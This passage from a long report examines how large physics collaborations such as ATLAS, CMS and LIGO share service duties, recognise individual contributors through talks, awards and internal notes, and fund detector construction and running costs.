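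Benslama proposes that members rank the shifts they would accept. A program then repeatedly gives the institute furthest behind on its quota the highest-ranked shift on its members' lists that the rules allow. Members can still decline. Institutes carry debts and surpluses into the next period. The collaboration can see each institute's share of nights, weekends and holidays, because an institute can meet its full quota without working a weekend. In a simulated collaboration of 48 institutes, the method filled 70 to 72 of the 72 places in each period. The simulation could not show how real members would behave, or what happens when nobody wants a particular shift, such as the last night before Christmas.

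The older remedy is to give extra credit for working nights and weekends, which probably helps. It doesn't help people who have time for service work but no money to travel, or people who could help only remotely, from time zones where the control room's night is their afternoon.

Members also overstate their hours. CLAS auditors found that overestimated FTE was the most common fault in the reports they checked, especially for committees and reviews, so CLAS (2024) sent out worked examples. In one, someone who spends four hours a day on a task for five days should report 0.0125 FTE, and a claim of 0.025 is "unacceptable". Early on in ATLAS, Stapnes complained instead that many people spent too much time worrying about special cases and borderline tasks.

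Letting members choose their tasks causes a subtler distortion. The Munich slides tell them that the "most comfortable way" to pay off the debt is an expert task related to their current work. This makes sense for a student, who learns more from such a task and probably does it better. Across a collaboration, though, the total can look healthy while particular jobs go undone. *CLAS Service Work Report* (Ilieva, 2026) gives the best public figures on this. CLAS members delivered 36.3 of an expected 38.9 FTE in 2025, or 93 per cent, but only 31 per cent of that work came from the collaboration's own list of needed tasks. Software made up 54 per cent of the total, up from 46 per cent the year before, while hardware fell from 15 per cent to 8. Hardware needs may also have fallen, so the shift is a warning sign but does not prove neglect.

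The load was also uneven. Of 44 institutions with service duties, 18 fell short in 2025, eight of them by more than half, and 19 did more than they owed. For 2026, institutions had promised 32.2 of the 40 FTE expected, or 80 per cent, a lower share than in the previous three years, and two had promised nothing.

### Expert jobs and short contracts

Counting hours gives two half-days from beginners the same weight as one day from an expert. That is fair enough for a shift with a checklist, and ATLAS tries to keep its shifters in practice by expecting each to take about 20 control-room shifts a year. But counting hours works badly for jobs that take a year to learn.

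*ADC FTE (D)evolution*, by Lassnig and Pacheco Pages, reported that the effort going into ATLAS's computing had fallen continuously since 2019, with larger drops in 2019–20 and 2023–24. Research grants had ended, and many of the people on them had also been keeping the system running. Operations were now "at critical level". Two people handled data management, giving 0.4 of a full-time equivalent (FTE) between them. Most of the 77 people involved gave less than a fifth of their time, and the infrastructure depended on commitments of 0.05 FTE, about two hours a week, from tens of people. Many critical services each depended on one overloaded person. Hardly any young people were joining, and coordination was taking up the senior experts' time.

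Twenty commitments of 0.05 FTE add up to one full-time person on paper, but they are no substitute for one when a service fails on a Saturday. A quota that sets only a total counts the two equally, and it may even encourage small commitments, because many institutes owe small amounts of work.

CMS (2022) gave a more positive account of its own computing operations. Interns, students and postdocs work there alongside permanent staff, and many move on to other jobs in physics. CMS presents this as a pipeline of trained engineers and scientists, and it may well be one. But every departure also means training a successor, and CMS noted in the same talk that its budget for paid operators was limited.

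### What happens to institutes that fall short

When a group does less than its share of the maintenance, the usual consequence is a message. The CMS constitution makes an institute's duties a condition of its members' authorship, but its article on those duties sets no penalty for an institute that delivers, say, 80 per cent of them. If an institute appears to be inactive, the chair of the collaboration board tries to contact it. Someone who loses authorship and whose service goes undone for four years has to qualify again as a newcomer. Expelling an institute takes two-thirds of the votes cast in the collaboration board. LIGO's council can expel a group by the same majority, but the draft rule is for wilful or egregious violations, and a shortfall of ten hours a week would hardly count as either.

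The Munich group's record is an example of an ordinary shortfall. By its own table, it had delivered about 70 per cent of its shifts and 80 per cent of its expert work in 2015. In October 2016 its figures for that year were 32 per cent for shifts and 40 per cent for expert work, though ATLAS often entered expert credit only in November or December. One member of the muon team had done about 68 shifts, more than the rest of the team together. The slides list no consequence for the institute, and there may have been none, because the final balance was calculated per funding agency.

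Even collecting statements of service takes effort. On 1 January 2025, two months after ePIC first asked its institutions for one, 41 of 178 had not supplied the data. According to ePIC (2025), members of its membership committee then wrote to each of them. CLAS had only two non-reporters for 2025, which Ilieva thought was due to repeated reminders before the deadline.

Incentives for individuals may work better than threats to institutes. In 2016, the ATLAS committee that chose conference speakers normally required at least 0.1 FTE of service over the previous three years, and scored candidates on how much they had done. The first full year of work earned five points and each further year 1.5, up to a maximum of 9.5. This gives a postdoc a personal reason to take shifts, because a conference talk is one of the few ways for one person to get noticed by the whole field. In 2011, the web page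 of the University of Liverpool's ATLAS group listed each member's shifts next to a smiley, from a big grin for the hardest workers to a sad face. Peer pressure of this kind is free and probably works in a group of twenty, where everyone knows who has been avoiding shifts.

The LISA Consortium, which is preparing a gravitational-wave detector in space, tries to share out work without counting hours. *LISA Consortium Policies and Procedures* (Caprini, Gair et al., 2025) suggests that core members spend at least a quarter of their research time on the consortium's work plan, but only as a guideline. The firm expectation is that they contribute significantly to at least one item a year. Members describe what they did in two or three sentences, which other core members can read. Project coordinators or a committee check some of the reports each year, and nobody knows in advance whose. Because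 members don't report hours, they aren't tempted to inflate them. But the consortium also can't calculate whether it is 5 or 50 FTE short, which an experiment with a control room to staff needs to know.

### The trouble with the word "service"

CMS told the European working group on recognition, which ATLAS also wrote to, it was concerned that technical work earns less respect than work that leads directly to a physics result. It said the very name "service work" "says it all". By then CMS had already changed the official name from "Experiment Service Pledges" to "Experimental Physics Responsibilities", the term in the 2015 constitution, but members kept saying "service". The São Paulo log still used the old name's initials in a heading for 2016.

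The quota may add to the problem. Members who owe a set number of months of upkeep have reason to do those months and stop, and to hope they go by quickly. The argument for quotas is that without them the work would fall on the conscientious, as the unpopular shifts still do. No collaboration has compared upkeep with and without quotas, so it is hard to say how much extra work they produce.

A quota demonstrably gives a collaboration information. ATLAS learned how many people its detector needed and where it was weak, and it discovered members who had been working for it without appearing correctly in its database. An institute leader can show a funding agency a number when asking for another post, but the quota doesn't create the post. In the ATLAS computing figures, two central software systems kept stable staffing while the operations around them lost people. Lassnig and Pacheco Pages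 attribute this to CERN's support for one, the American ATLAS groups' support for the other, and a wider community that works on both.

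## Making one person's work visible to employers

A university hiring committee rarely sees a collaboration's service records, which show who kept the detector running. It gets a publication list, and two postdocs who joined ATLAS in the same month can submit the same 300 papers, even if one spent four years on tracking software and the other measured the mass of the Higgs boson. The committee has to use other evidence to tell them apart, and members who work on lasers or solids may not know how to interpret it.

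In 2015 the European Physical Society and the European Committee for Future Accelerators (ECFA), through which physicists in CERN's member countries plan the field's long-term future, wrote a guide for outside committees. According to the European Physical Society's *Recommendations for evaluation of experimental particle physicists* (2015), the guide kept to the spirit of the 2008 IUPAP report but described what collaborations do in practice, because they had not followed IUPAP's recommendations to the letter. Bentvelsen (2018), in *Recognition of Individuals in Large Collaborations*, advised Dutch colleagues to keep a personal web page, list only the papers they had contributed to, and mention how much competition there was for each conference talk, though much of this information rests on the candidate's word.

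### The 2018 survey

In spring 2018 ECFA set up a working group to find out how physicists felt about the problem. The group first questioned the leaders of experiments and received replies from 21 experiments. It then ran an online survey of members of large collaborations for about a month. ECFA (2018) counted 1,355 participants when the survey closed in late October. Other accounts give 1,347, the number of completed forms.

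For most questions, participants marked how far they agreed with a statement, such as "I perceive that my technical contributions get adequate recognition in my collaboration". The analysts scored the answers from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement. In another question, participants divided 30 coins among possible reasons for wanting recognition: the next job or promotion, scientific reputation, fair treatment and personal well-being. Anyone who didn't care about recognition could put the coins on that instead.

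According to CERN Courier's *Standing out from the crowd* (2019), 44 per cent of respondents were permanent staff, about 440 (a third) were postdocs or junior staff, and about 300 (22 per cent) were doctoral students. More than 80 per cent worked on experiments at the Large Hadron Collider. ECFA published the opinions as plots of scores, split by career stage, collaboration size, country and other characteristics, without percentages for each group. The plots show which groups were less happy, but the size of the gap is hard to measure.

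Alphabetical author lists were popular at every career stage and in collaborations of every size, which Bentvelsen called one of the surprises. Conference talks caused more dissatisfaction. The larger the collaboration, the less its members agreed that its guidelines for speakers let them be creative and show their talents, and postdocs and junior staff disagreed most. Members of LHCb, a smaller experiment at the same collider, were happier than those of CMS and especially ATLAS. Mid-career members were also less satisfied than permanent staff with the recognition of their technical work, and respondents generally thought that scientists outside the field had too little information to judge them.

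The sample was self-selected, and fewer than half of the survey page's 3,194 visits ended in a completed form. According to CERN Courier, the main collider experiments had more than 5,000 physicists, at most about a fifth of whom can have answered. Bentvelsen pointed out that permanent staff were heavily over-represented. They were often the most content, so the overall average probably understates younger people's complaints. But people with a grievance also have more reason to fill in a form about recognition, and nobody knows which effect was larger. ECFA decided not to release the raw data, so outsiders can't reweight the answers to find out.

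A later survey gives some support to the main findings. *Results of the 2022 ECFA Early-Career Researchers Panel survey on career prospects* (Allen, Augsten and colleagues, 2024) covers 759 early-career particle physicists, most of them doctoral students, who answered between September 2022 and March 2023. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the fairness of their group's or collaboration's publication rules 3.9 on average, and the fairness of how it chooses speakers the same. They were satisfied with their visibility inside the collaboration but dissatisfied with it outside. The score for choosing speakers looks better than the 2018 results, but this question was about fairness, whereas many of the 2018 complaints were about creative freedom.

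### What the 2022 joint report asked for

ECFA then formed a working group with its counterparts in nuclear and astroparticle physics. ATLAS and CMS sent this group the comments on service work and authorship described earlier. The group approached 81 collaborations with at least 40 members each, and 64 took part. In *Recognition of Individuals in Large Collaborations*, Boumediene, Gangler and colleagues (2022) mostly collected practices that some collaborations already used and asked the others to consider them.

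Several recommendations would add information to a paper without shortening its author list. A collaboration can name a member of the analysis team as corresponding author, who can use the role as proof of leadership. Its publication board can certify in writing who the key contributors were, and the paper can cite the doctoral theses behind the result. The group also wanted faster internal reviews, and noted that some smaller collaborations plan an analysis around the length of a student's thesis or a postdoc's contract.

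The working group had no power to impose any of this and left each collaboration to decide what to adopt. But it concluded that the problem was so urgent that "more drastic measures and even a change of culture may be required".

It is hard to say what has changed since, because nobody seems to have published a count. The starting point is better documented. ECFA's *Recognition of individuals in large collaborations* (2020) summarizes what the particle physics collaborations thought while the group was still at work. They generally accepted awards, public software and short author lists for technical papers. They were still debating whether management should certify individual contributions for CVs, and most resisted publishing internal notes. Many of the practices in the 2022 report therefore predate it.

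Early-career researchers were still raising the subject in 2025, when about a hundred of them helped draft the *Early Career Researcher Input to the European Strategy for Particle Physics Update* (2025). Its recommendations cover recognition, careers and well-being. ECFA's early-career panel endorsed the paper and chose about 17 recommendations as priorities. The panel was still organising the follow-up when it presented these priorities.

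### Posts and talks

A convener coordinates a working group, for example the physicists who study the top quark. Holding the post is evidence that colleagues trusted someone to organise other people's work and settle technical arguments. Respondents to the 2018 survey thought convenerships very important for judging a scientist's success, although most younger respondents were neutral or disagreed when asked whether the selection of conveners was transparent enough.

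In ATLAS, a search committee appoints the conveners of the main physics groups after a call for nominations. The physics coordinators appoint subgroup conveners, and the conveners choose the contact person for each analysis. Members surveyed by ATLAS's Early Career Scientists Board were reasonably satisfied with the transparency of elections but less satisfied with the transparency of appointments made by individuals. The junior posts filled this way are the ones a postdoc is most likely to get. A convenership also takes a lot of time, so it may not help a young physicist who still needs results of her own.

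Few people outside the field know what a convener does. None of the particle physics collaborations that answered the joint working group had a way for an external referee to find out. Boumediene and colleagues recommended an easy remedy, publishing the list of conveners with a description of each one's responsibilities.

Conference talks are easier for outsiders to understand, though they can mislead. ATLAS ranks possible speakers by their contributions to the experiment, nominations from project leaders, activity coordinators and their own institutes, and the time since their last talk, weighted by the importance of that talk and its conference. ATLAS reviewed the system after the 2018 survey, and since September 2020 members have also been able to volunteer for specific topics at specific conferences.

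Suppose ATLAS needs someone to present its Higgs results at a conference in Japan. The system's organisers combine the Speakers Committee's selections with the names of volunteers, sort them all by rank and draw up a shortlist. A postdoc can volunteer to be considered for a conference she cares about, but this doesn't raise her rank, and she has to meet the minimum service work that ATLAS still requires of speakers. The talk may go to a colleague who has waited longer or done more for the detector, even if the postdoc knows the subject better.

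The talk is therefore a reward for service and patience as well as for physics. ATLAS also encourages speakers to present the collaboration's newest results, which other people may have produced. A hiring committee that sees "Higgs results from ATLAS" on a CV can conclude that colleagues thought well of the speaker, but not that she made the measurement. Some other collaborations assign talks to the people who did the work whenever they can. Boumediene and colleagues suggested adding talks in which speakers present their own work and interpretation based on the experiment's data, and talks that explain a single measurement in depth. Either would show the audience more of what the speaker can do.

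ATLAS makes some exceptions that help junior and technical people. It reserves certain talks for early-career members, typically students who have never given one, and a talk on the detector's performance doesn't lengthen the wait for the next invitation. People can still receive invitations for up to six months after leaving the collaboration, which helps postdocs between jobs.

### Prizes, records and letters

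Since 2014, ATLAS has given Outstanding Achievement Awards every year or two to individuals or small teams for work in areas such as detector systems, technical coordination, upgrades or outreach. Physics analysis is not eligible, and there is some emphasis on people early in their careers. ATLAS has also given thesis awards since 2010, which can be for physics analysis, to five or six students a year. If its 1,200 or so physics doctoral students take four years each, about one in fifty wins a thesis award.

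At that rate, prizes can help a few people a great deal but can't make everyone else's work visible. Smaller collaborations tend to avoid prizes for fear of internal competition, and one collaboration warned the working group that physicists may regard a prize for detector work as second-tier. Outsiders also can't tell how selective an internal prize is. Some collaborations instead give "builder" status to everyone who has done a certain amount of infrastructure work. This recognizes more people without making them compete, but it is weaker evidence that a particular person is exceptional.

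Internal databases cover far more of the work. ATLAS's database, Glance, records each member's roles and a growing amount of information on individual contributions. Any member can consult it to write a CV or a reference letter. Organisers and the people who look after the detector get credit in it, as well as analysts. But employers can't see it, so a candidate has to copy the entries out, and a committee has to take the copy on trust. One hadron physics collaboration officially certifies a member's contributions on request.

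Public code is the only one of these records that strangers can check. ATLAS keeps its reconstruction software, which turns the detector's electrical signals into particle tracks and energies, in a public repository, and members can point employers to the parts they wrote. This rewards programmers, especially those who write new code rather than answer users' questions or keep old computers running. Neither public code nor citations of software papers help people whose work left no product. ATLAS gave the example of a group that develops one of two rival technologies for the same job and sees the collaboration choose the other. The group's work may still have been essential to a good choice.

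Reference letters have to fill most of these gaps. A good letter can explain that the candidate spent a year finding out why one part of the detector mismeasured energy, and why that mattered to fifty papers. But the writer must have seen the work, so Boumediene and colleagues want senior scientists to stay active in the working groups that postdocs lead. One comment from the astroparticle collaborations was that recommendations should help bright people, not only socially able ones.

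Letters are also subject to rules that suit other fields better. Funding agencies often ask for letters from people who have never published with the candidate. For an ATLAS member, that excludes everyone on the author list, and so nearly everybody who has watched her work. Employers outside universities sometimes don't ask for letters at all.

### Should internal notes be public?

The internal notes behind published papers describe the method in detail and already contain much of what a hiring committee wants to know, including who did the analysis, but outsiders can't read them.

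The strongest practical argument for publishing these notes is that a postdoc's note may be complete while she is applying for jobs, whereas the paper may come out after her contract has ended. If the note were public, a hiring committee could read what she did without relying on her supervisor's letter. Some collaborations expected authors to write better notes if outsiders could read them. Others argued that the public has a claim to the documentation because public money paid for the experiments.

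However, De Almeida Dias and Vincter, speaking for ATLAS, feared that two tiers of physicist would emerge. They expected committees to start counting notes soon, and students to see that analysis got them jobs and technical work did not. ATLAS added that analysts need the help least, since their work already leads to publications that a letter can explain. For the same reason, it opposed compiling public statistics from the notes.

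Other collaborations worried about mistakes in unpolished documents, rivals using unpublished ideas, and outsiders misreading jargon and preliminary numbers. Several said that reviewing the notes properly would take effort away from papers. Some also expected members to write more notes than the science needed once notes counted towards their careers.

ATLAS's argument is strongest for jobs that only particle physicists apply for. If two ATLAS postdocs compete for one of these, public notes would help the analyst but not the calibration expert. The argument is weakest for an open position in a general physics department, where both may compete with a candidate from a smaller field who has four first-author papers. In that case, keeping the notes private hurts the analyst without helping the calibration expert.

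Respondents to the 2018 survey were sharply divided on whether to publish the existing notes, and the average scores of ATLAS and CMS members differed more on this question than on most others. Respondents were much more positive about a new kind of public note, written by members for outside readers, on methods, simulations, algorithms and software. These notes would answer the two-tier objection better, because the people who calibrate the detector or write its software could publish them too. Someone would still have to review the notes, and ATLAS's rejection of short-author papers based on simulated data suggests it would expect disputes over who should be named as an author.

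A few collaborations take a less disruptive approach and let applicants show internal documents to a selection committee. One publishes the names of a note's authors but not the note itself. These measures give employers some evidence without exposing unreviewed results, though a list of names still favours analysts unless technical work gets its own notes. ATLAS has tightened the author lists of its notes and asks for more detail on what each person did. This gives referees better material for their letters, but outsiders still depend on those letters as much as before.

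### Do specialists get permanent jobs?

Many physicists believe that people who specialise in instruments or software find it harder to get a permanent post than people who analyse data. They may be right, but most of the evidence is opinion, and nobody appears to have published the figures needed to test this.

The most widely quoted numbers come from another ECFA survey in 2018, of people doing detector research and development. Among respondents, 39 per cent saw career opportunities for detector experts in research, 66 per cent in industry, and 80 per cent in service-sector jobs that need advanced software skills (ECFA 2018). Many commented that physics analysis was better rewarded. The *Physics Briefing Book* (2019), which informed Europe's strategy for the field, cites the same percentages and concludes that few attractive careers exist for instrumentation or computing experts. But no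 analysts answered the same question, and they might have been just as pessimistic. Allen and colleagues found that 57 per cent of early-career physicists of all kinds wanted to stay in the field, but only 12 per cent thought their chances of doing so were pretty good.

The newsletter also breaks down the detector workforce of 2,890 full-time equivalents. Permanent physicists made up 24 per cent of it and postdocs 13 per cent. Permanent jobs in detector development evidently exist, but a permanent physicist may hold a post for thirty years and a postdoc for three, so many postdocs can come and go for each permanent job that falls vacant.

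Many younger physicists think instrumentation work helps their careers, despite the usual complaint that employers undervalue it. *Results of the 2021 ECFA Early-Career Researcher Survey on Training in Instrumentation* (Aggarwal, Amendola and colleagues, 2021) reports that, of 470 people who gave a view, 307 called such work a benefit to their career and 67 a liability. These figures may overstate how much physics employers value the work, because the survey went out partly through mailing lists for detector developers and some respondents may have had careers in industry in mind. In the comments, respondents complained of a lack of permanent positions for detector physicists. One had heard after a job interview that they had done too much instrumentation and not enough analysis. This is direct evidence of a hiring bias against instrumentation, but it is a single case.

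There is reason to expect a real difference, because instrument work produces fewer papers and a department that hires on papers will tend to pass over the people who do it. But companies want their skills, and some specialists leave physics for better offers, so a low rate of permanent academic posts would not by itself prove that universities had rejected them.

Proposals for improving their prospects date back to at least 2001, when *Large Surveys in Cosmology*, an article on sky surveys, suggested that employers count software packages and management achievements as well as journal papers, and that national laboratories give some of the development work to staff with permanent posts. In 2019, the *Physics Briefing Book* similarly asked laboratories to create prestigious career paths for instrumentation and computing experts.

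At a training symposium in 2021, participants proposed counting the permanent posts that go mainly to instrumentation. That would help, but comparing the job prospects of instrumentation specialists and analysts would also require knowing how many of each were looking for a post. Large collaborations already have some of this information, because their databases show who worked on what. They would need to add where each person went after leaving.

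## Paying for construction and upkeep

In ATLAS and CMS, most of the money for detector specialists' posts, spare parts, cooling and electricity comes from the institutes and the agencies that fund them. Each agency or institute signs one memorandum of understanding for building the detector and another for maintaining and operating it.

### Building the detector

The construction memorandum divides the detector into parts and lists who will deliver each one. In CMS, for example, gas-filled drift tubes track muons, heavier relatives of the electron, in the central part of the detector. Nine institutes promised to deliver this system, at an agreed value of about 20.7 million Swiss francs. (In 2023 a franc was worth slightly more than a US dollar.) An annex to CERN's *Memorandum of Understanding for Maintenance and Operation of the CMS Detector* (2002) lists Italy's share of that value as 54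 per cent, Germany's as 21 per cent and Spain's as 15 per cent, with CERN, China and Austria covering the rest.

Promising to supply a part instead of a sum of money lets an agency spend the money on its own universities and local firms. It also leaves much of the risk with whoever made the promise, because the collaboration needs working drift tubes whatever they cost.

A university can win a grant for a new muon detector, and its students can write theses about it, but few groups would apply for money to pour the concrete an experiment also needs. Collaborations therefore also ask for cash for a common fund, and Wells describes how they use it to buy infrastructure jointly. For the detector upgrades now under way, ATLAS planned to collect 24.4 million francs in equal yearly amounts from 2018 to 2026. CMS planned to collect 25 million, about a tenth of what it then expected its whole upgrade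 to cost, according to CERN's *Report of the Scrutiny Group to the LHC RRB, October 2023* (2023).

The cash part has proved hard to estimate. By 2023 CMS thought it needed 30.3 million francs. The carbon dioxide cooling for parts of the detector required more supporting equipment than planned, and lowering large, heavy components into the cavern took extra money. CMS also needed temporary surface buildings, on a concrete slab that alone would cost about a million francs.

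ATLAS has had similar trouble. *第61回 LHC RRB 報告* (2025), notes by the Japanese particle physics laboratory KEK on a meeting of the Resources Review Board, reports that ATLAS was comparing the real prices of items bought through CERN with the values in its memorandum. The delegates planned to settle the shortfall in April 2026, including who would cover it. ATLAS's managers also asked for a reserve of up to 2.4 million francs to react quickly to surprises. The delegates would not approve it at that meeting and left it for further discussion with the funding agencies.

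### Dividing the running costs

The CMS upkeep memorandum starts from the principle that every institute takes part in maintenance and operation and pays a fair share of the common costs. Its second principle is that an institute that supplied equipment also helps provide the people who keep it working. The yearly maintenance and operation budget has three categories, according to who pays.

Category A covers shared costs, such as the magnet, gas supplies, cranes, secretaries and the computers that process data while the detector is running. All the agencies pay for these. Category B covers the costs of individual subsystems, such as spare electronics, power supplies and technicians. The institutes responsible for each subsystem pay for these. Category C covers what CERN pays for as host, including radiation safety, lifts and office space.

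Each institute is responsible for its own subsystem, but if a problem requires major modifications, the whole collaboration takes it on after asking the review board to approve the case and the funding. Otherwise, a small group could face a bill it could not afford because its part of the detector failed.

Each agency pays a share of the common costs in proportion to the number of its scientists who hold doctorates and have the right to sign the collaboration's papers. CMS counted 1,027 such people for 2002. The United States had 283 of them and owed 27.6 per cent, while Cyprus had two and owed 0.2 per cent. Doctoral students do not increase an agency's share, even if they sign papers. Agencies normally pay in cash. The review board can accept work or equipment instead in exceptional cases, but every institute still owes a minimum amount of cash.

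The two large experiments asked for similar sums for 2024, according to CERN's scrutiny report:

| Cost | Who pays | ATLAS (million francs) | CMS (million francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared costs, without power | All agencies, by number of authors with doctorates | 13.1 | 13.6 |
| Subsystem costs | Institutes responsible for each subsystem, and their agencies | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| Power | CERN for its member states; other countries pay part of their share | 2.2 | 1.7 |
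| Total | | 21.4 | 22.3 |

Staff account for most of the subsystem costs. CMS asked for 4.7 of its 7.0 million francs to pay staff hired at CERN, and ATLAS asked for 3.6 of its 6.1 million. Some CMS subsystems handle no cash because their institutes supply everything in kind.

Getting so many agencies to sign took years. Taiwan's signed in July 2002, the British and American agencies that autumn, and Turkey's in March 2003. Petrilli (2008) reported in April that CMS had yet to send the memorandum to the agencies of six countries, including Brazil and Mexico.

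### One year's budget

In October 2022, CMS forecast that it would need 13.41 million francs for shared costs in 2024. In April 2023 it brought a formal request to the Resources Review Board, along with its 2022 accounts and projections up to 2027. Fifteen years earlier, according to Petrilli, CMS's own finance board checked the shared costs before anyone outside the collaboration did.

The Scrutiny Group, a technical committee that serves all four large experiments at the collider, carries out the outside examination. Under the 2002 rules, the funding agencies' side chooses six members and CERN chooses four. The agencies normally choose people from large and small countries, including both CERN member and non-member states. By 2023 the group had grown to 13 people, including a secretary and a specialist in service contracts (Sandaker, 2023, *Report of the Scrutiny Group to the LHC RRBs*).

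The group met the experiments on 16 and 17 May. A few members checked CMS's figures in more detail over the summer, and the whole group met the experiments again on 19 and 20 September to settle the remaining questions. CMS's request was now 13.55 million francs, 144,000 more than the forecast. Higher subsistence payments, more staff for a gas system and a more expensive contract for the carbon dioxide cooling had added 208,000, and CMS had saved 64,000 elsewhere. The group recommended approval in time for the board's October meeting.

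Besides the 1 per cent increase, the group was reviewing a much larger shortfall. In late 2022 CMS had said it needed another six million francs for shared costs, mainly for work on things like its electrical infrastructure. By the time of the report, CMS's technical coordinators and CERN had found four of the six million. The group judged the need well justified, but pointed out that CMS had left out the cost of dismantling old detector parts. It asked for a plan showing the agencies the experiment's total annual cost to them.

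Once the board approves a budget, CERN invoices each agency in Swiss francs. Under the 2002 memorandum, half the money is due by 10 February and the rest by 10 June, and CERN makes any adjustments the following year. If the board cannot agree on a budget or on how to divide it, the last agreed arrangement stays in force.

The 2026 budget followed the same calendar. The requests were on the board's agenda on 28 April 2025, according to KEK (2025). The Scrutiny Group found no problems with them, and ATLAS received approval on 27 October, about two months before the money was needed.

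### What ten authors cost

ATLAS's shared costs for 2024 were 13.108 million francs, excluding power. By its own figures, it had 1,967 authors with doctorates that year. If ATLAS counts people as the CMS memorandum does, the cost is about 6,660 francs per author, and an institute with ten owes about 67,000 francs a year. On the CMS timetable, its agency would pay 33,500 francs by February and the same by June. An institute outside CERN's member states would also owe something for power.

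The cost per person depends on how many people share the bill. According to the Japanese notes, ATLAS had 2,544 authors in October 2025, down from 2,889 in its 2024 count. If the same proportion held doctorates as in 2024, the share for ten doctorate holders would be about 77,000 francs of the 13.3 million that ATLAS had projected for 2026. The magnet needs the same cooling however many people sign the papers, so a new institute lowers everyone else's bill, which gives existing members a financial reason to welcome newcomers.

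Institutes also contribute more in work than in cash. At the 2016 rates in the Munich slides, ten authors owe 2.57 full-time equivalents of expert work a year, on top of their shifts. ATLAS's budget tables value one full-time year of work by institute staff at 90,000 francs. At that rate, the expert work alone would be worth about 231,000 francs, more than three times the invoice.

An institute that joins late also pays an entry fee, because it contributed nothing to building the detector. ATLAS puts this money towards upgrades. CMS spends much of it on helping the new institute settle in, for example by paying for its members to stay at CERN.

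### Paying for the right to sign

CMS requires an upkeep fee before a new physicist or engineer can sign papers. The fee is that person's part of the shared costs. CMS exempts doctoral students, in line with the formula used to calculate the bill.

The fee gives team leaders a reason to list only real contributors as authors. If CMS's fee is close to ATLAS's, listing a retired colleague as a courtesy would cost about as much each year as a few conference trips. However, the fee may also keep real contributors in poorer departments off the list, because a leader who can't afford the fee for a second postdoc may leave that postdoc without signing rights, however much they have done for the detector.

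The rule works best on newcomers. It would be much harder to use against an agency that already has 80 authors and pays late, because removing their names would punish people who had no part in the delay, including some who would be running the control room at the time.

### Late payers and leavers

The upkeep memorandum is not legally binding, but its signatories acknowledge that the experiment depends on everyone keeping to it. If an agency defaults, the collaboration tries to negotiate, followed by the review board if that fails. If both fail, a dispute between agencies goes to arbitration through the president of CERN's council. The memorandum allows for "specific action against the defaulter" but doesn't define it.

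Late payment is common. ATLAS was due 14.7 million francs in 2022 and received 12.7 million, or 86 per cent. In May 2022 CMS had still not received 12.4 per cent of its money for 2021, though a year later the equivalent figure had fallen to 6.7 per cent. One country's payment towards an earlier CMS upgrade was several years overdue in 2023. According to CERN's report, the Scrutiny Group "strongly" encouraged the country to agree on a solution, and there seems to have been no stronger sanction available.

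The experiments cope by keeping money in reserve. At the end of 2022 ATLAS had 1.9 million francs in cash for shared costs, enough for about six weeks at that year's rate of spending. CMS and ATLAS also keep special accounts for replacing computers. They may overdraw these accounts when a large purchase falls due and refill them over the following years. In 2022 CMS took about a million francs from its account and finished the year 1.2 million francs overdrawn.

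To stop reserves from growing too large, the agencies and experiments agreed that subsystems should carry over no more than about 30 per cent of a year's budget. ATLAS's subsystems held 41 per cent at the end of 2022, so it planned to return about a million francs to the agencies by 2026. The limit prevents groups from asking for more than they need, but it also stops them from saving much for a bad year.

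An agency that wants to leave CMS must give 18 months' written notice, and it negotiates compensation through CERN. The remaining agencies must cover any costs the compensation doesn't. After CERN decided to end its cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus, CMS expected a gap of about 10 million francs in its upgrade funding, which it proposed to share among the other agencies.

### LIGO's single funder

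The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is LIGO's main funder and pays most of the cost of running its two American detectors, at Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana. The California Institute of Technology and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology run the detectors for the NSF, and British, German and Australian agencies have contributed equipment.

The Trump administration's budget request for the 2026 fiscal year, published in May 2025, would have cut the NSF's total budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. It would have reduced funding for LIGO's operations from about $48 million to $29 million, with only one of the two sites running.

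The scientific loss would have been much greater than the 40 per cent saving. Researchers trust a faint signal largely because it appears at both American sites within milliseconds, whereas a passing lorry shakes only one. The difference in arrival time also helps them locate the source in the sky. Virgo and KAGRA could provide part of that information, but both are less sensitive than the American detectors.

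Congress rejected most of the overall cut. The House committee had proposed $7 billion for the NSF and the Senate committee $9 billion, and the spending law that the president signed in January 2026 provided $8.75 billion, about 3 per cent less than before. That removed the main financial reason for closing a site. LIGO still has no permanent guarantee of funding, because its running costs come out of the same NSF account as research grants, and the agency has considerable freedom in dividing it.

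LIGO's staff had spent almost eight months not knowing whether half the observatory would close. During that time the federal government also shut down for 43 days because Congress had not passed a budget. At the LHC, by contrast, the old arrangement continues if the funders disagree.

### How the two models compare

Sandaker's figures for the four large LHC experiments show that shared funding can be steady. Their combined upkeep budgets, excluding power, rose from 47.5 million francs in the 2015 review to 50.6 million in the 2023 review. The total isn't comparable to LIGO's $48 million, despite being close to it, because LIGO's money covers the instrument and the staff who run it, while the LHC figure leaves out the accelerator and most of the work that institutes do without charge.

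The LHC's funders divide its costs, which reduces the risk from losing any one of them. The United States, the largest contributor to CMS, owed just over a quarter of the shared costs in 2002, so its withdrawal would severely harm the experiment but probably not end it. LIGO has no comparable protection, and copying the LHC's formula might not provide it, because American institutes make up so much of LIGO that the NSF would probably still pay the largest share by far.

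The LHC experiments also depend on CERN more than their formula suggests. CERN covers the host's costs and its member states' power, and it helped CMS find most of the six million it was missing. It can do this because its member states contribute cash each year based on the size of their economies. Engelen and 't Hart (2021), in *CERN*, attribute much of the laboratory's success to more than six decades of consistent support from those governments. An experiment with 30 funders and no such host would be much less stable.

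The LHC's rules deal with free riding better than LIGO's do. An institute that wants its physicists to sign papers has to contribute money as well as work, and everyone can see how the bill is calculated. In LIGO, a foreign group can use the data from the American detectors in return for its labour, while the NSF pays to run them. The NSF has accepted this for decades, presumably because it wants the science enough to pay for it whatever others contribute. LIGO's arrangement is much cheaper to administer, because it needs no Scrutiny Group or dozens of invoices, but it depends on one government continuing to make the project a priority.

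New equipment usually attracts money more easily than upkeep, as it did at LIGO. The NSF pays for large construction projects from a separate account, but the money to run a finished observatory competes with grants to individual scientists. In 2019 British and Australian funders joined the NSF in paying for an upgrade of the detectors, but the NSF still paid to run them afterwards. A foreign agency can point to new mirrors as its contribution more easily than to the electricity that runs the detectors.

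At the LHC, funding agencies have approved routine upkeep more readily than extra money for construction. They approved ATLAS's running costs for 2026 at the same meeting where they held back its reserve for the upgrade. Upkeep requests come every year, change little and use an existing formula, whereas each construction overrun leads to a new argument about who should pay.

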